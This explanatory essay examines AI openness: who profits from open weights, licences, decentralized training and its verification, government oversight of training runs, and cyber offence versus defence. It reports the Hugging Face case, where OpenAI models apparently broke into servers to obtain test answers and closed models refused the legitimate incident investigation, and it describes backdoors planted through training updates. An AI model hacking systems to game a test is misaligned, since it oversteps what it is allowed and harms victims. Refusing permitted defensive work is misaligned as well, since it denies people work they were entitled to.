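An open-weight release gives away only part of an AI system. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides such a system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open. The components cover the core, the application layer and the people who do the work. The table uses this list to show who gains when a component is open and who usually keeps control.

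| Component | Who gains when it is open | Who usually keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Start-ups and researchers who can't afford their own chips | Chip companies, cloud companies and electricity suppliers |
| Data | Developers and researchers without a large archive | Publishers, social networks and other owners of private collections |
| Source code | Engineers who want to check or repeat the training | Companies that can afford to run the code at full scale |
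| Weights | Application companies, hosts and researchers | The developer, who decides what the next version will be |
| System prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers | Users who want to know what those instructions are | The company that runs the service |
| Operational controls and records, such as filters and logs | Auditors and safety researchers | The company that runs the service |
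| Applications | Firms that build competing interfaces and tools | Companies that already have the customers |
| Human labour | Engineers who want to change jobs, and people who label data | Employers |

Opening the weights shifts more control than the table shows. The hospital firm that runs its own copy can write its own system prompt, choose its own filters and keep its own logs, so it gains control of two more components along with the weights. But the critics' argument is mostly about compute, data, labour and customers, which the firm doesn't get by downloading the weights.

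Compute is the hardest of these to open. A few companies design and make the leading chips, and developers who build their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, find it hard to switch suppliers. In some places, new data centres wait five to seven years for a grid connection. Data can be expensive too. Large AI companies have paid $25 million to $50 million or more for private collections. Nobel and colleagues argue that models trained only on public data rarely match those trained on carefully chosen private data.

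Contracts often stop skilled workers from taking their knowledge to another company. Google DeepMind has made some senior researchers take up to a year of paid leave before joining a competitor. The people who rate and label models' answers, often low-paid contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines, have much less bargaining power than these researchers. Publishing a model's weights does not change their pay or working conditions.

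One closed component can also cancel much of the benefit of an open one. If a company publishes all the code for its application but runs it on a rented closed model, users still can't see or change how the model behaves. Nobel and colleagues call this "cascading closedness".

### Who collects the savings from a free model

A free model can let the owners of chips charge more for them. Suppose hospitals would each pay up to 100 a month for a tool that drafts discharge letters, and the firms that make such tools spend 20 per hospital on everything except the model and the chips. If the model costs 40, a firm can pay at most 40 for chips, but with a free model it can pay up to 80.

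Now suppose there are only enough chips to serve 600 hospitals. The firms will bid against one another until chips cost close to 80. Hospitals will still pay 100, and the chip owners will collect all the savings from the free model.

If chips are plentiful, the hospitals gain instead. If anyone can supply the chips for 10, competition between the firms will bring the tool's price down to about 30, from 70 when the model cost 40. An open model can therefore make either customers or chip owners richer, depending on how scarce the chips are.

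Conditions have recently been closer to the first case. Nobel and colleagues report that demand for Nvidia's best chips far exceeds supply. They also report that British regulators found in July 2025 that Amazon's and Microsoft's dominance of cloud computing was harming competition. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the markets for AI chips and cloud computing, and Scott notes that all four signed the Open Weights letter. The theory predicts that they would sign, though a company can also believe in a letter that benefits it.

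Open weights can also weaken a chip company, because anyone who has the weights can choose which hardware to run them on. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with documentation for running it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Blanco. Apple adapted Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to run well on its own devices, and Google is adapting its cloud so that Hugging Face's open models can run on Google's chips. This gives customers alternatives to Nvidia, but Apple and Google have a commercial reason to help, since they want people to use their own closed hardware.

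Some companies release models to gain influence. Nobel and colleagues think Meta published Llama's weights partly so that developers around the world would build tools for it and make its design the standard. A free model also made it harder for OpenAI to charge for a similar one, and helped Meta recruit researchers who wanted to publish their work. These motives can fade. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

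Some supporters of open models make an argument that also supports the critics' case. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, written for the investment firm a16z, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that the United States should lead in open AI because whoever supplies the models that others build on can influence the technology's direction, incentives and norms. If they are right, giving a model away can increase its developer's power.

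### Closed improvements to an open model

A company can take an open model, improve it and keep the improved version private. The improvements can be large. Z.ai, for example, attributed GLM-5.3's big gains over GLM-5.2 at building cyberattacks to further training. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but a company that did similar work on someone else's model might not publish the result.

The licence determines whether a company that builds on an open core must share its changes. Some free software has a "copyleft" licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Leading open-weight models generally have permissive licences, such as MIT, or custom ones, so companies can build closed products on them.

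Companies with many customers can also see where their products fail and train the next version on what they learn. The developer of an open model can't see what happens on other people's private copies, and outside researchers see even less. Over time, the best version of an open model may be one that a company has improved and kept closed.

Goertzel recognised this problem years before he proposed the split controller. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he wrote that if live AI systems learn from private data and operate out of public view, open code is "not providing much protection against centralized control". This was one reason he wanted the running system, as well as the code, to belong to a network.

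These advantages don't always go to the largest companies. Start-ups earned most of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, so new firms can still win customers. But an open core would do little to stop a few of them from becoming dominant.

### Licences that change after people depend on them

Companies can also give software away until many people rely on it and then restrict the next version. MongoDB did this with its database in 2018, Elastic with its search software in 2021, and HashiCorp with Terraform, a program for setting up cloud services, in 2023. Each company changed its licence to stop or discourage others from selling its software as a competing service.

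The companies that changed their licences complained, reasonably, that cloud companies were selling popular free software as a service and contributing little to its development. Some in the industry call this "the Amazon problem". The new licences gave the original companies more control, but partly so that they could resist much larger ones.

A new licence normally applies only to new versions, so nobody lost the software they already had. The same is generally true of open-weight models. But some developers have written limits on large companies into the licence from the start.

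| Model | Who needs separate permission or review |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Businesses that sell access to the model, once they pass $20 million in revenue |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Companies that host models for others and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model | Nobody |

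Moonshot's condition is a greater threat than Z.ai's to the benefits that supporters promise, because its threshold is much lower. It can affect medium-sized hosts, and competition between those hosts is what keeps an open model cheap. Z.ai's condition affects only giant companies, and Blanco notes that for everyone else the licence works much like the MIT licence. Z.ai's condition might even disperse power slightly by making the largest cloud companies pass a security review, although Z.ai alone decides what that review involves.

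### Android

Android is the clearest example of a company controlling an open product through the layer above it. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* says Android runs on about 70 percent of smartphones. Google publishes the operating system's basic code, and anyone can copy and change it. But much of what buyers expect from an Android phone is closed and belongs to Google, including the Play Store, Maps and YouTube. Many apps from other companies also rely on Google's closed software to send notifications or find the user's location. A manufacturer needs Google's permission to include Google's apps or this software.

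In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, mostly over the conditions it set for manufacturers who wanted the Play Store on their Android devices. They had to install Google's search app and browser as well, and promise not to sell any device that ran a version of Android Google had not approved. The Commission found that this promise had prevented several large manufacturers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android. A European court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine slightly.

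Amazon had the code, plenty of money and many skilled engineers. It could sell its own Fire tablets, but it couldn't get its fork of Android onto other companies' phones, so the legal freedom to copy Android was worth much less than it seemed. Nobel and colleagues conclude that openness brought Google more apps and customers without creating new competitors.

Huawei's experience suggests that Google's power over phone manufacturers came from its control of the apps and services that run on Android. In 2019 American trade restrictions cut Huawei off from Google's closed services, but it could still use Android's open code. Its new phones then sold poorly outside China, where buyers expected Google's apps. The open code did give manufacturers real independence inside China, where Google's services were already unavailable and Huawei and its competitors had been selling Android phones with their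 own app stores for years.

AI has no close equivalent of the Play Store yet. The nearest might be a popular assistant that remembers years of a person's conversations and connects to their email, calendar and bank. Many businesses can change the model inside an application more easily than a phone maker can replace Google's services. Open standards such as the Model Context Protocol help, but Nobel and colleagues warn that dominant companies have supported open standards before, then returned to closed ones once they had enough customers.

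### Linux, forks and competing hosts

Supporters reply that open software has often taken power from established companies. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries recalls that when he looked for Linux work in 1998, recruiters told him all the jobs were in Solaris, a closed system that then dominated servers. He later worked for Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, so he isn't a neutral observer, but Linux did take over the market. Jeffries puts Solaris's share at less than 1 percent.

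Android is built on Linux, so much the same free code helped businesses escape closed systems on servers and helped Google dominate phones. People who run servers can choose and replace each part of the system, whereas most phone buyers keep whatever the manufacturer installed and want the app store they know. The hospital software firm resembles the people who run servers, because its engineers can test several models and switch. Someone who talks to the assistant on their phone every day is more like the typical phone buyer. An open core will probably protect businesses with technical staff more than it protects the general public.

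Forks have also given software users protection. Within weeks of HashiCorp's licence change, other companies had copied the last open version of Terraform and started a project now called OpenTofu. When the database company Redis restricted its licence in 2024, developers created Valkey in the same way. Elastic brought back an open-source option in 2024 and Redis did so in 2025, probably partly because of competition from forks. But Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, so some of the power that Redis lost went to the cloud companies it had been trying to restrain.

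A copied AI model is harder to keep developing than copied database software. A small team can fix the database's bugs and add features for years. People with a copied model can fine-tune it, but keeping up with its developer's next version may take a training run they can't afford.

Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open model, subject to its licence, without having to recover the cost of training it. Competition between these hosts should push the price towards the cost of running the model. If one host raises its price or bans a customer, the customer can get the same model elsewhere.

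Blanco found that, eight days after GLM-5.3's release, people had published several compressed versions that need less memory, and one set had more than 74,000 downloads. Seven software systems could run the model. These figures show that many people can get the model and that hosts have a choice of tools, but not how many independent hosts have paying customers. Most of these hosts still need chips from a few suppliers.

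### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Prices are one way to test who gets the savings from an open model. If customers pay less for applications after a strong open model appears, the savings are reaching them. If application prices barely move while chip rental prices rise, the chip owners are collecting the savings, as in the example of the 600 hospitals. Researchers would have to allow for other causes, since chip prices also rise when more people use closed models.

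The critics' case also depends on who hosts the open models. If people mostly use them through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, those companies can still decide which models to offer and whom to serve, although a customer can take the same weights elsewhere. The case is weaker if many independent hosts and private servers handle most of the use. The available market surveys don't show which is true.

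A third source of evidence is what happens when a developer restricts its models or stops releasing them. No leading AI model has a well-known equivalent of OpenTofu, a copy that outsiders develop independently of the original company. But users may not need one if they can move to another developer's open model. People had downloaded Llama 1.2 billion times by April 2025, which looked like the kind of dominance the critics feared, but by late 2026 most of the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies.

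Meta's strategy therefore didn't give it lasting control of the core, despite an enormous number of downloads. This is good evidence against the idea that whoever supplies a popular open model will dominate the industry. It is much weaker evidence about the owners of chips and cloud services, because they could earn money whichever model people chose.

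## Can a leading core be built without a central owner?

The companies that make the strongest models can put tens of thousands of chips at one or a few sites they control. If people and institutions with fewer chips could pool them over the internet, an open core would no longer depend on one company's willingness to publish its weights. Engineers have trained models of up to 72 billion weights this way. But the largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train leading models, and a single organisation usually directed the work.

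### Why training usually happens in one place

At each training step, a model processes a batch of text, and the training program calculates how to change every weight so that the model would have predicted that text slightly better. To save time, developers give each of many chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. The chips must then average their proposed changes, called gradients, before starting the next step, or the copies will diverge.

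The gradients take up about as much space as the model itself, so this exchange needs very fast links. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of links inside a server at hundreds of gigabytes a second, and of those between servers in a data centre at tens. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousandth as much as the links between servers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), if home users trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion weights, in the ordinary way, each exchange would take about eight days at a typical upload speed. The run would need some 235,000 exchanges and take about 5,000 years.

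Ordinary training also stops whenever one chip fails. Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but each time the engineers could replace the faulty part and resume from a saved copy. Strangers' computers drop out much more often, and nobody can send an engineer to fix them.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. One round works like this:

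1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, often 100 or more.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the sites average these differences.
4. An "outer optimizer", a rule for updating the shared model, applies the average to the starting weights. Every site begins the next round from the result.

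Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round, θᵢ the weights at site i after it has trained alone, and k the number of sites. The update rule is:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ. Suppose one weight starts at 10 and three sites change it to 9.0, 8.8 and 9.2. The differences are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1.0, so the new shared weight is 9.0. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has fallen for several rounds in a row falls a little further than it would with simple subtraction.

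Training sites can spend much less time exchanging data if they round the numbers they send and send them less often. A model with 10 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 160 gigabits. Sending that over a link of 1 gigabit a second takes 160 seconds, and ordinary training would have to do it at every step. Rounding each number to 8 bits cuts the time to 80 seconds. If the sites also exchange only once every 100 steps, the average falls to 0.8 seconds a step, 200 times less than in ordinary training.

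This calculation counts a single one-way transfer. In practice each site must send and receive, and the usual method moves about twice the model's size over every participant's link. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports a 400-fold saving from the same two measures, because it starts from 32-bit numbers.

Letting each site train alone for longer also lowers the model's quality. Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight sites matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later experiments were less favourable. According to Epoch AI, a run across eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computing power as a run at one site to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one site, but nobody has tested the method at that scale.

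### The largest runs

A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each text token (a word or part of a word, not a blockchain token). The table applies this estimate to four training runs conducted over the internet.

| Model | Year | Weights | Text tokens | Operations (in units of 10²²) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 | Vetted providers |
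| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 | Vetted participants |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 | Anyone with suitable chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 | Anyone the company's gatekeeper program admitted |

The company Prime Intellect showed with INTELLECT-1 that DiLoCo could work across continents. Thirty providers lent chips, and up to 112 Nvidia H100s ran at once. Each site trained alone for about 38 minutes between exchanges, which took one to seven minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips spent 83 percent of the time computing with sites on different continents, and 96 percent with all sites in the United States.

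Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that strangers can train a useful model together. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the run, with an average of about 17 contributing to each round. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them much further than INTELLECT-1 had. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This shrank the block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The site added what it had left out to later updates. Sites trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took only 70 seconds.

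On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent, Covenant-72B scored 67.1. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6, INTELLECT-1 32.7 and Consilience, an unfinished model from Nous Research, 24.2. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several common-sense tests, though Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison shows that a network open to strangers could match a good data-centre model from 2023, but it doesn't isolate the effect of decentralized training because the two models were trained on different data. By 2026 the best open-weight models were far better than either, and the best closed models were better still.

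"Anyone could join" is also an overstatement, because each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a server with eight costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. That left room for companies and well-funded enthusiasts, but not for someone with a gaming computer.

Pluralis-8B used much cheaper machines. Over 40 days, contributors ran 330 computers, most with consumer graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine only one. Text passed through a machine at every stage, and the software compressed the signals between machines about a hundredfold so that an ordinary internet connection could carry them. If a machine disappeared, the software sent its work to another with the same stage, which allowed the run to continue through 607 departures. For the same computing power, the run achieved 63 percent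 as much training as a data centre with H100s would have.

This design is also meant to be closer to Goertzel's network than to an ordinary open-weights model, because no contributor ever holds the complete model. But Pluralis ran the services that saved copies of the model during training, so contributors still had to trust the company.

### Partners who keep their data

Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's consortium, is at a much earlier stage. The Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* describes a May 2026 meeting in Paris where about 30 researchers and partners produced an initial design. By September, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights while keeping their data on site. Only partner institutions took part.

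The early results show how hard it is to combine unequal partners. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished first and used only a couple of its partner's updates. Halving the number of exchanges, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. Douillard and colleagues found a much smaller decline, but a small trial with mismatched sites is a poor guide to what a better-run project could achieve.

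The consortium aims to let societies shape AI to their own values. However, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values without significantly changing how it behaved in open-ended use. AI Alliance published this result along with its successes. It plans a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and a leading one from the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the computing power, data and money.

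### Who directs a shared run

These projects have spread the hardware much more widely than the decision-making. During the Covenant-72B run, fewer participants joined than planned, so the organisers lengthened the training schedule. When progress stalled near the end, they reduced the size of the shared updates. Someone had to make those choices quickly, which would have been difficult by a vote of 70 strangers. The AI Alliance likewise plans to have a central team combine its partners' work. This fits Nathan Lambert's view that a good training run needs a single team.

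A central team doesn't have to own the model it builds. Covenant AI released its weights under a permissive licence, so anyone who dislikes its decisions can fork the model. They would, however, have to assemble another network to train a successor.

### How far behind the networks are

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It thought existing techniques could probably support training at the scale of the leading models, but getting enough chips was the harder problem. The largest active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, had about a three-hundredth of the useful capacity of a leading data centre.

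The computing power used to train decentralized models had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in leading runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in roughly five years. That now looks optimistic, because 20-fold growth from the largest decentralized run of 2025 would have meant a run of at least 500 × 10²² operations in 2026, but Covenant-72B used about 48 × 10²².

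Two older projects suggest how large such a network could get. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough capacity at its peak to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same amount could have bought enough AI chips to train a leading model in 2025. But Bitcoin's operators earn money directly from their work, and nobody has yet found an equally dependable way to pay people for training a model. Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks were unlikely to catch up this decade.

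Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may suit scattered machines better than the earlier stages do. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour what worked. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and separate machines can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines, many of them run by outside volunteers, to generate attempts for an existing model with 32 billion weights. These machines supplied four times as much computing power as the ones that updated the weights.

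This matters because developers now get large improvements from such training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A network could improve an open-weight model without matching the cost of the original, but it would still depend on somebody else to provide that first model. Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, which suggests that a company with enough chips in one place still prefers to use them there.

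### Checking work from strangers

A participant who earns rewards for training has an incentive to cheat, perhaps by copying someone else's update or sending random numbers. A saboteur might try to damage the model or teach it a hidden behaviour. INTELLECT-1 avoided most of these risks by accepting only providers its organisers had approved. Covenant-72B could not restrict participation in this way, so it used Gauntlet, a system in which a program called a validator scores the updates.

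The validator first looks for simple faults, such as a participant whose copy of the model is out of sync with the shared one. It then samples participants and measures how well the model predicts some text before and after adding each one's update. A useful update should improve the predictions, and should help more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it helps more on other text, the participant probably copied the work or skipped it, and the score becomes negative. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator chose 17.

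The system also limits the size of every update. Suppose four honest sites propose to lower a weight by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a saboteur proposes to raise it by 100. A plain average would raise the weight by 19.2 and probably ruin the model. If the system first shrinks the saboteur's update to the median size, 1.0, the average still lowers the weight, though by 0.6 instead of the 1.0 that the honest sites alone would have produced.

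These checks work best against laziness and crude sabotage. A patient attacker could train on the assigned text but add a few examples that train the model to misbehave when given a secret phrase. The update would still improve ordinary predictions, so it could pass the checks. Averaging would dilute the hidden behaviour, but the attacker could include the examples in every round or control several participants. The behaviour would be as hard to find in the published weights as the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe.

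*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) surveys stronger ways to check a stranger's computation. Some chips have a sealed area that can certify which program it ran. Cryptographic proofs can show that a calculation was correct, and checking one usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation. A network can also give the same job to several participants and compare their answers. All of these methods can catch someone who runs the wrong program, but they can't show whether the data going into the right program was trustworthy, so a network also has to control who supplies the training text.

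The validator is a point of control because it determines whose work enters the model and who gets paid. In Pluralis-8B, a single program called the Authorizer admitted every machine and assigned it a stage. Whoever runs such a program can exclude people from a network that is in principle open to everyone.

### Who pays

**Crypto tokens.** Covenant-72B's participants earned Bittensor tokens, whose value depends on what buyers will pay. This raised a large amount of computing power without a company or government paying for it directly. But participants can leave when the price falls, and disputes over who controls Bittensor add another risk. Allen and colleagues complain that the industry has mostly shown that it can train large models this way, without rigorously comparing the cost with that of using a data centre. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell whether the networks are efficient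 or whether enthusiastic token buyers are covering their extra costs.

Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from the model's earnings. If nobody can extract the full weights, customers have to pay to use the model through the network, and the people who trained it can share the revenue. This would be a steadier source of income than a token's price. It would also give up the free copying that most supporters of an open core want, but free copying earns contributors little.

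**States.** India has awarded $112 million to BharatGen, a Tapestry partner and consortium led by IIT Bombay, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how developers in Europe worked out how to train a model with about a trillion weights on shared public computers, which many had thought unfeasible. Governments can pay for a core that earns no profit, and they already own large computers. But they can also attach conditions or cancel the budget after an election, and supporters who fear state control of AI will not want a core that depends on one government.

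**Philanthropy.** The most ambitious fully open run of 2026 is Marin, which began at Stanford and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena. In August it started training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active at a time, on 18 trillion text tokens. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) explains that the team publishes its data, design and predictions during the run, so outsiders can follow its mistakes as well as its successes. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the training compute at about 270 × 10²² operations, more than five times Covenant-72B's.

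The foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing for Marin, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). With one donor, a staff of ten could attempt a far larger training run than any network of strangers had completed. Marin is open-source AI in the strict sense, but one organisation runs the project, and its largest gift came from a fortune made by selling chips.

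**Companies that profit from applications.** Firms that need a core could pay for it together, as in the consortium Lambert expects, or one firm could train models to attract customers to its other products. Prime Intellect is moving in the second direction and now sells training services, computing power and access to models. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the company's programming assistant, Prime Agent, has had more than 300,000 downloads since August 2026. Although Prime Intellect is a pioneer of decentralized training, its assistant did the demanding work of rewriting its own code with GLM-5.3, a core that a Chinese company had trained centrally and given away. That choice made business sense, but it also shows why application companies may not pay for a shared core while somebody else supplies a better one for free.

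Of these sources, states and wealthy donors currently seem the most able to pay for a large open model, but both tend to fund one organisation whose chips are in one place. Tokens have brought in more independent participants but have paid for smaller training runs. No source has yet paid for a core that is both near the frontier and free of a central owner.

### What governments can see

Many proposals for regulating advanced AI depend on governments being able to find the computers that train it. A giant data centre is easy to detect, and few organisations own one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that this could change if a large company spreads a training run across several of its own sites, or if a community trains a model over the internet with nobody in overall control.

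Companies already have a reason to spread out their training, because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. But the sites would be too large to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use more than 800 megawatts on average, over twice as much as xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis did at first. Regulators would have to count the sites together, since a rule that counted each one separately might miss the run.

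Thousands of small sites would be harder to find than a large data centre. Epoch AI points out that rules enforced through large data centres can't reach a model trained without one. But the networks so far have been easy to find. They need to recruit strangers, so they advertise, publish live dashboards and, in Covenant-72B's case, record participants on a public blockchain.

A secret run near the frontier would be much harder to organise. The largest data centres at the end of 2025 each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. At eight chips per participant, a network would need 37,500 participants to match one of these data centres, and at least one participant would probably reveal the secret. A state could avoid recruiting participants by spreading its own chips over many modest buildings. It would still have to buy the chips, so sales records might reveal the run even if satellite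 pictures didn't.

A government that can see a run may still be unable to stop it, because no single government has authority over participants in dozens of countries. But these networks are not fully decentralized. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged every update through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and Pluralis-8B relied on one company's gatekeeper. A government could have disrupted either run with an order to a single firm, much as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. Engineers could design later networks without these dependencies, but the networks would be slower or harder to manage.

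The counterargument is therefore strong for training a leading model from scratch but weaker for improving an existing one. Further training usually takes much less computing power, and INTELLECT-2 showed that scattered machines can do much of it. A government that watches only for enormous training runs could miss a dangerous improvement to an existing model, even if decentralized networks never catch up.

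## Has open release helped attackers more than defenders?

Laboratory tests show that open-weight models can attack software about as well as the best closed models could roughly half a year earlier. The tests don't show whether attackers or defenders have gained more. A hospital's security team can find and fix a flaw with the same model that a criminal gang uses to find it and break in.

### Marginal risk

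Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the dispute into a question that evidence could answer in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the danger of an open model is the marginal risk it adds, and that earlier studies of misuse had mostly failed to measure this. Their framework has six steps. Applied to gangs that lock hospitals' records and demand a ransom, they are:

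1. Identify the threat. Here, a gang uses an open model to break into hospital networks.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how often gangs already do this without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and police work.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. With the open model, gangs might attack more hospitals, or do so more cheaply, than with closed models and ordinary hacking tools.
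5. Ask how easily hospitals could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with the same model.
6. State what is uncertain and what the estimate assumes.

The fifth step matters because a model can help attackers and still make hospitals safer. Suppose gangs would break into 100 hospitals a year without the model. With it they could break into 130, but hospitals that use it to find and repair flaws prevent 40 of those break-ins, which leaves 90.

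In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for hacking but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made easy to produce and which were hard to defend against. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They say it is plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence already justifies urgent action.

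### The defenders' advantages

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who started the Meta team that tested leading models' hacking abilities (ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*), thinks defenders can gain more than attackers. Saxe points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more chips. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can test it with AI before releasing it.

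Saxe also argues that AI adds little marginal risk from skilled, well-funded teams, because they can already break into almost any organisation. Defenders have more to gain from a new tool, in his view, because they are losing. He notes that for several years criminals have had AI that can write convincing scam messages, but they have not transformed their methods. The argument is weaker for unskilled attackers, because AI could let many more of them do what only experts can do now.

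Defenders have already used AI to find many software flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai has also offered to scan free software for its maintainers. Both companies are promoting their own models. A flaw also stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

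Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, doubts that defenders can keep up. He describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because another program on it depends on software older than the iPhone. An attacker can have AI build and test attacks on tens of thousands of targets over lunch, while a defender may need committee approval and money from next year's budget.

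His objection is about speed. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix, and a hospital takes 20 days to install it. Criminals can study the fix to find the flaw, but they need 30 days to build an attack, so the hospital is safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day and the hospital's to ten, the hospital is exposed for nine days, even though it installs the fix twice as fast.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that this window was shrinking, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). Attacks on known flaws are also cheap. In Anthropic's testing, one cost $20.40 to build, Blanco reports.

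Defenders also won't benefit equally. *The dual-use gap* argues that small organisations, local governments and volunteers who maintain free software may lack the tools and staff to use defensive AI, even if it improves faster than offensive AI. A clinic with nobody to run a free model, for example, wouldn't benefit from it. Companies in the application layer could help by building security products on a core model, which is why Saxe wants them to have the best models. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that governments can shift the balance by funding research that helps defenders more than attackers.

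### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, but staff had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

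Hugging Face's staff first gave the log to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a security team from a hacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. AI agents based on it reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

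Closed models from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a test. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose models they were, and it used an open-weight model to help investigate the attack.

Supporters of open models quickly cited the case. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the safeguards had harmed defence. Andrew Ng, in *When guardrails go wrong*, called the case a clear example of how open models increase safety.

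The company's own, more careful disclosure recommended that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it rarely refuses this kind of work. Critics dislike that trait, and the model would have been equally unlikely to refuse a criminal.

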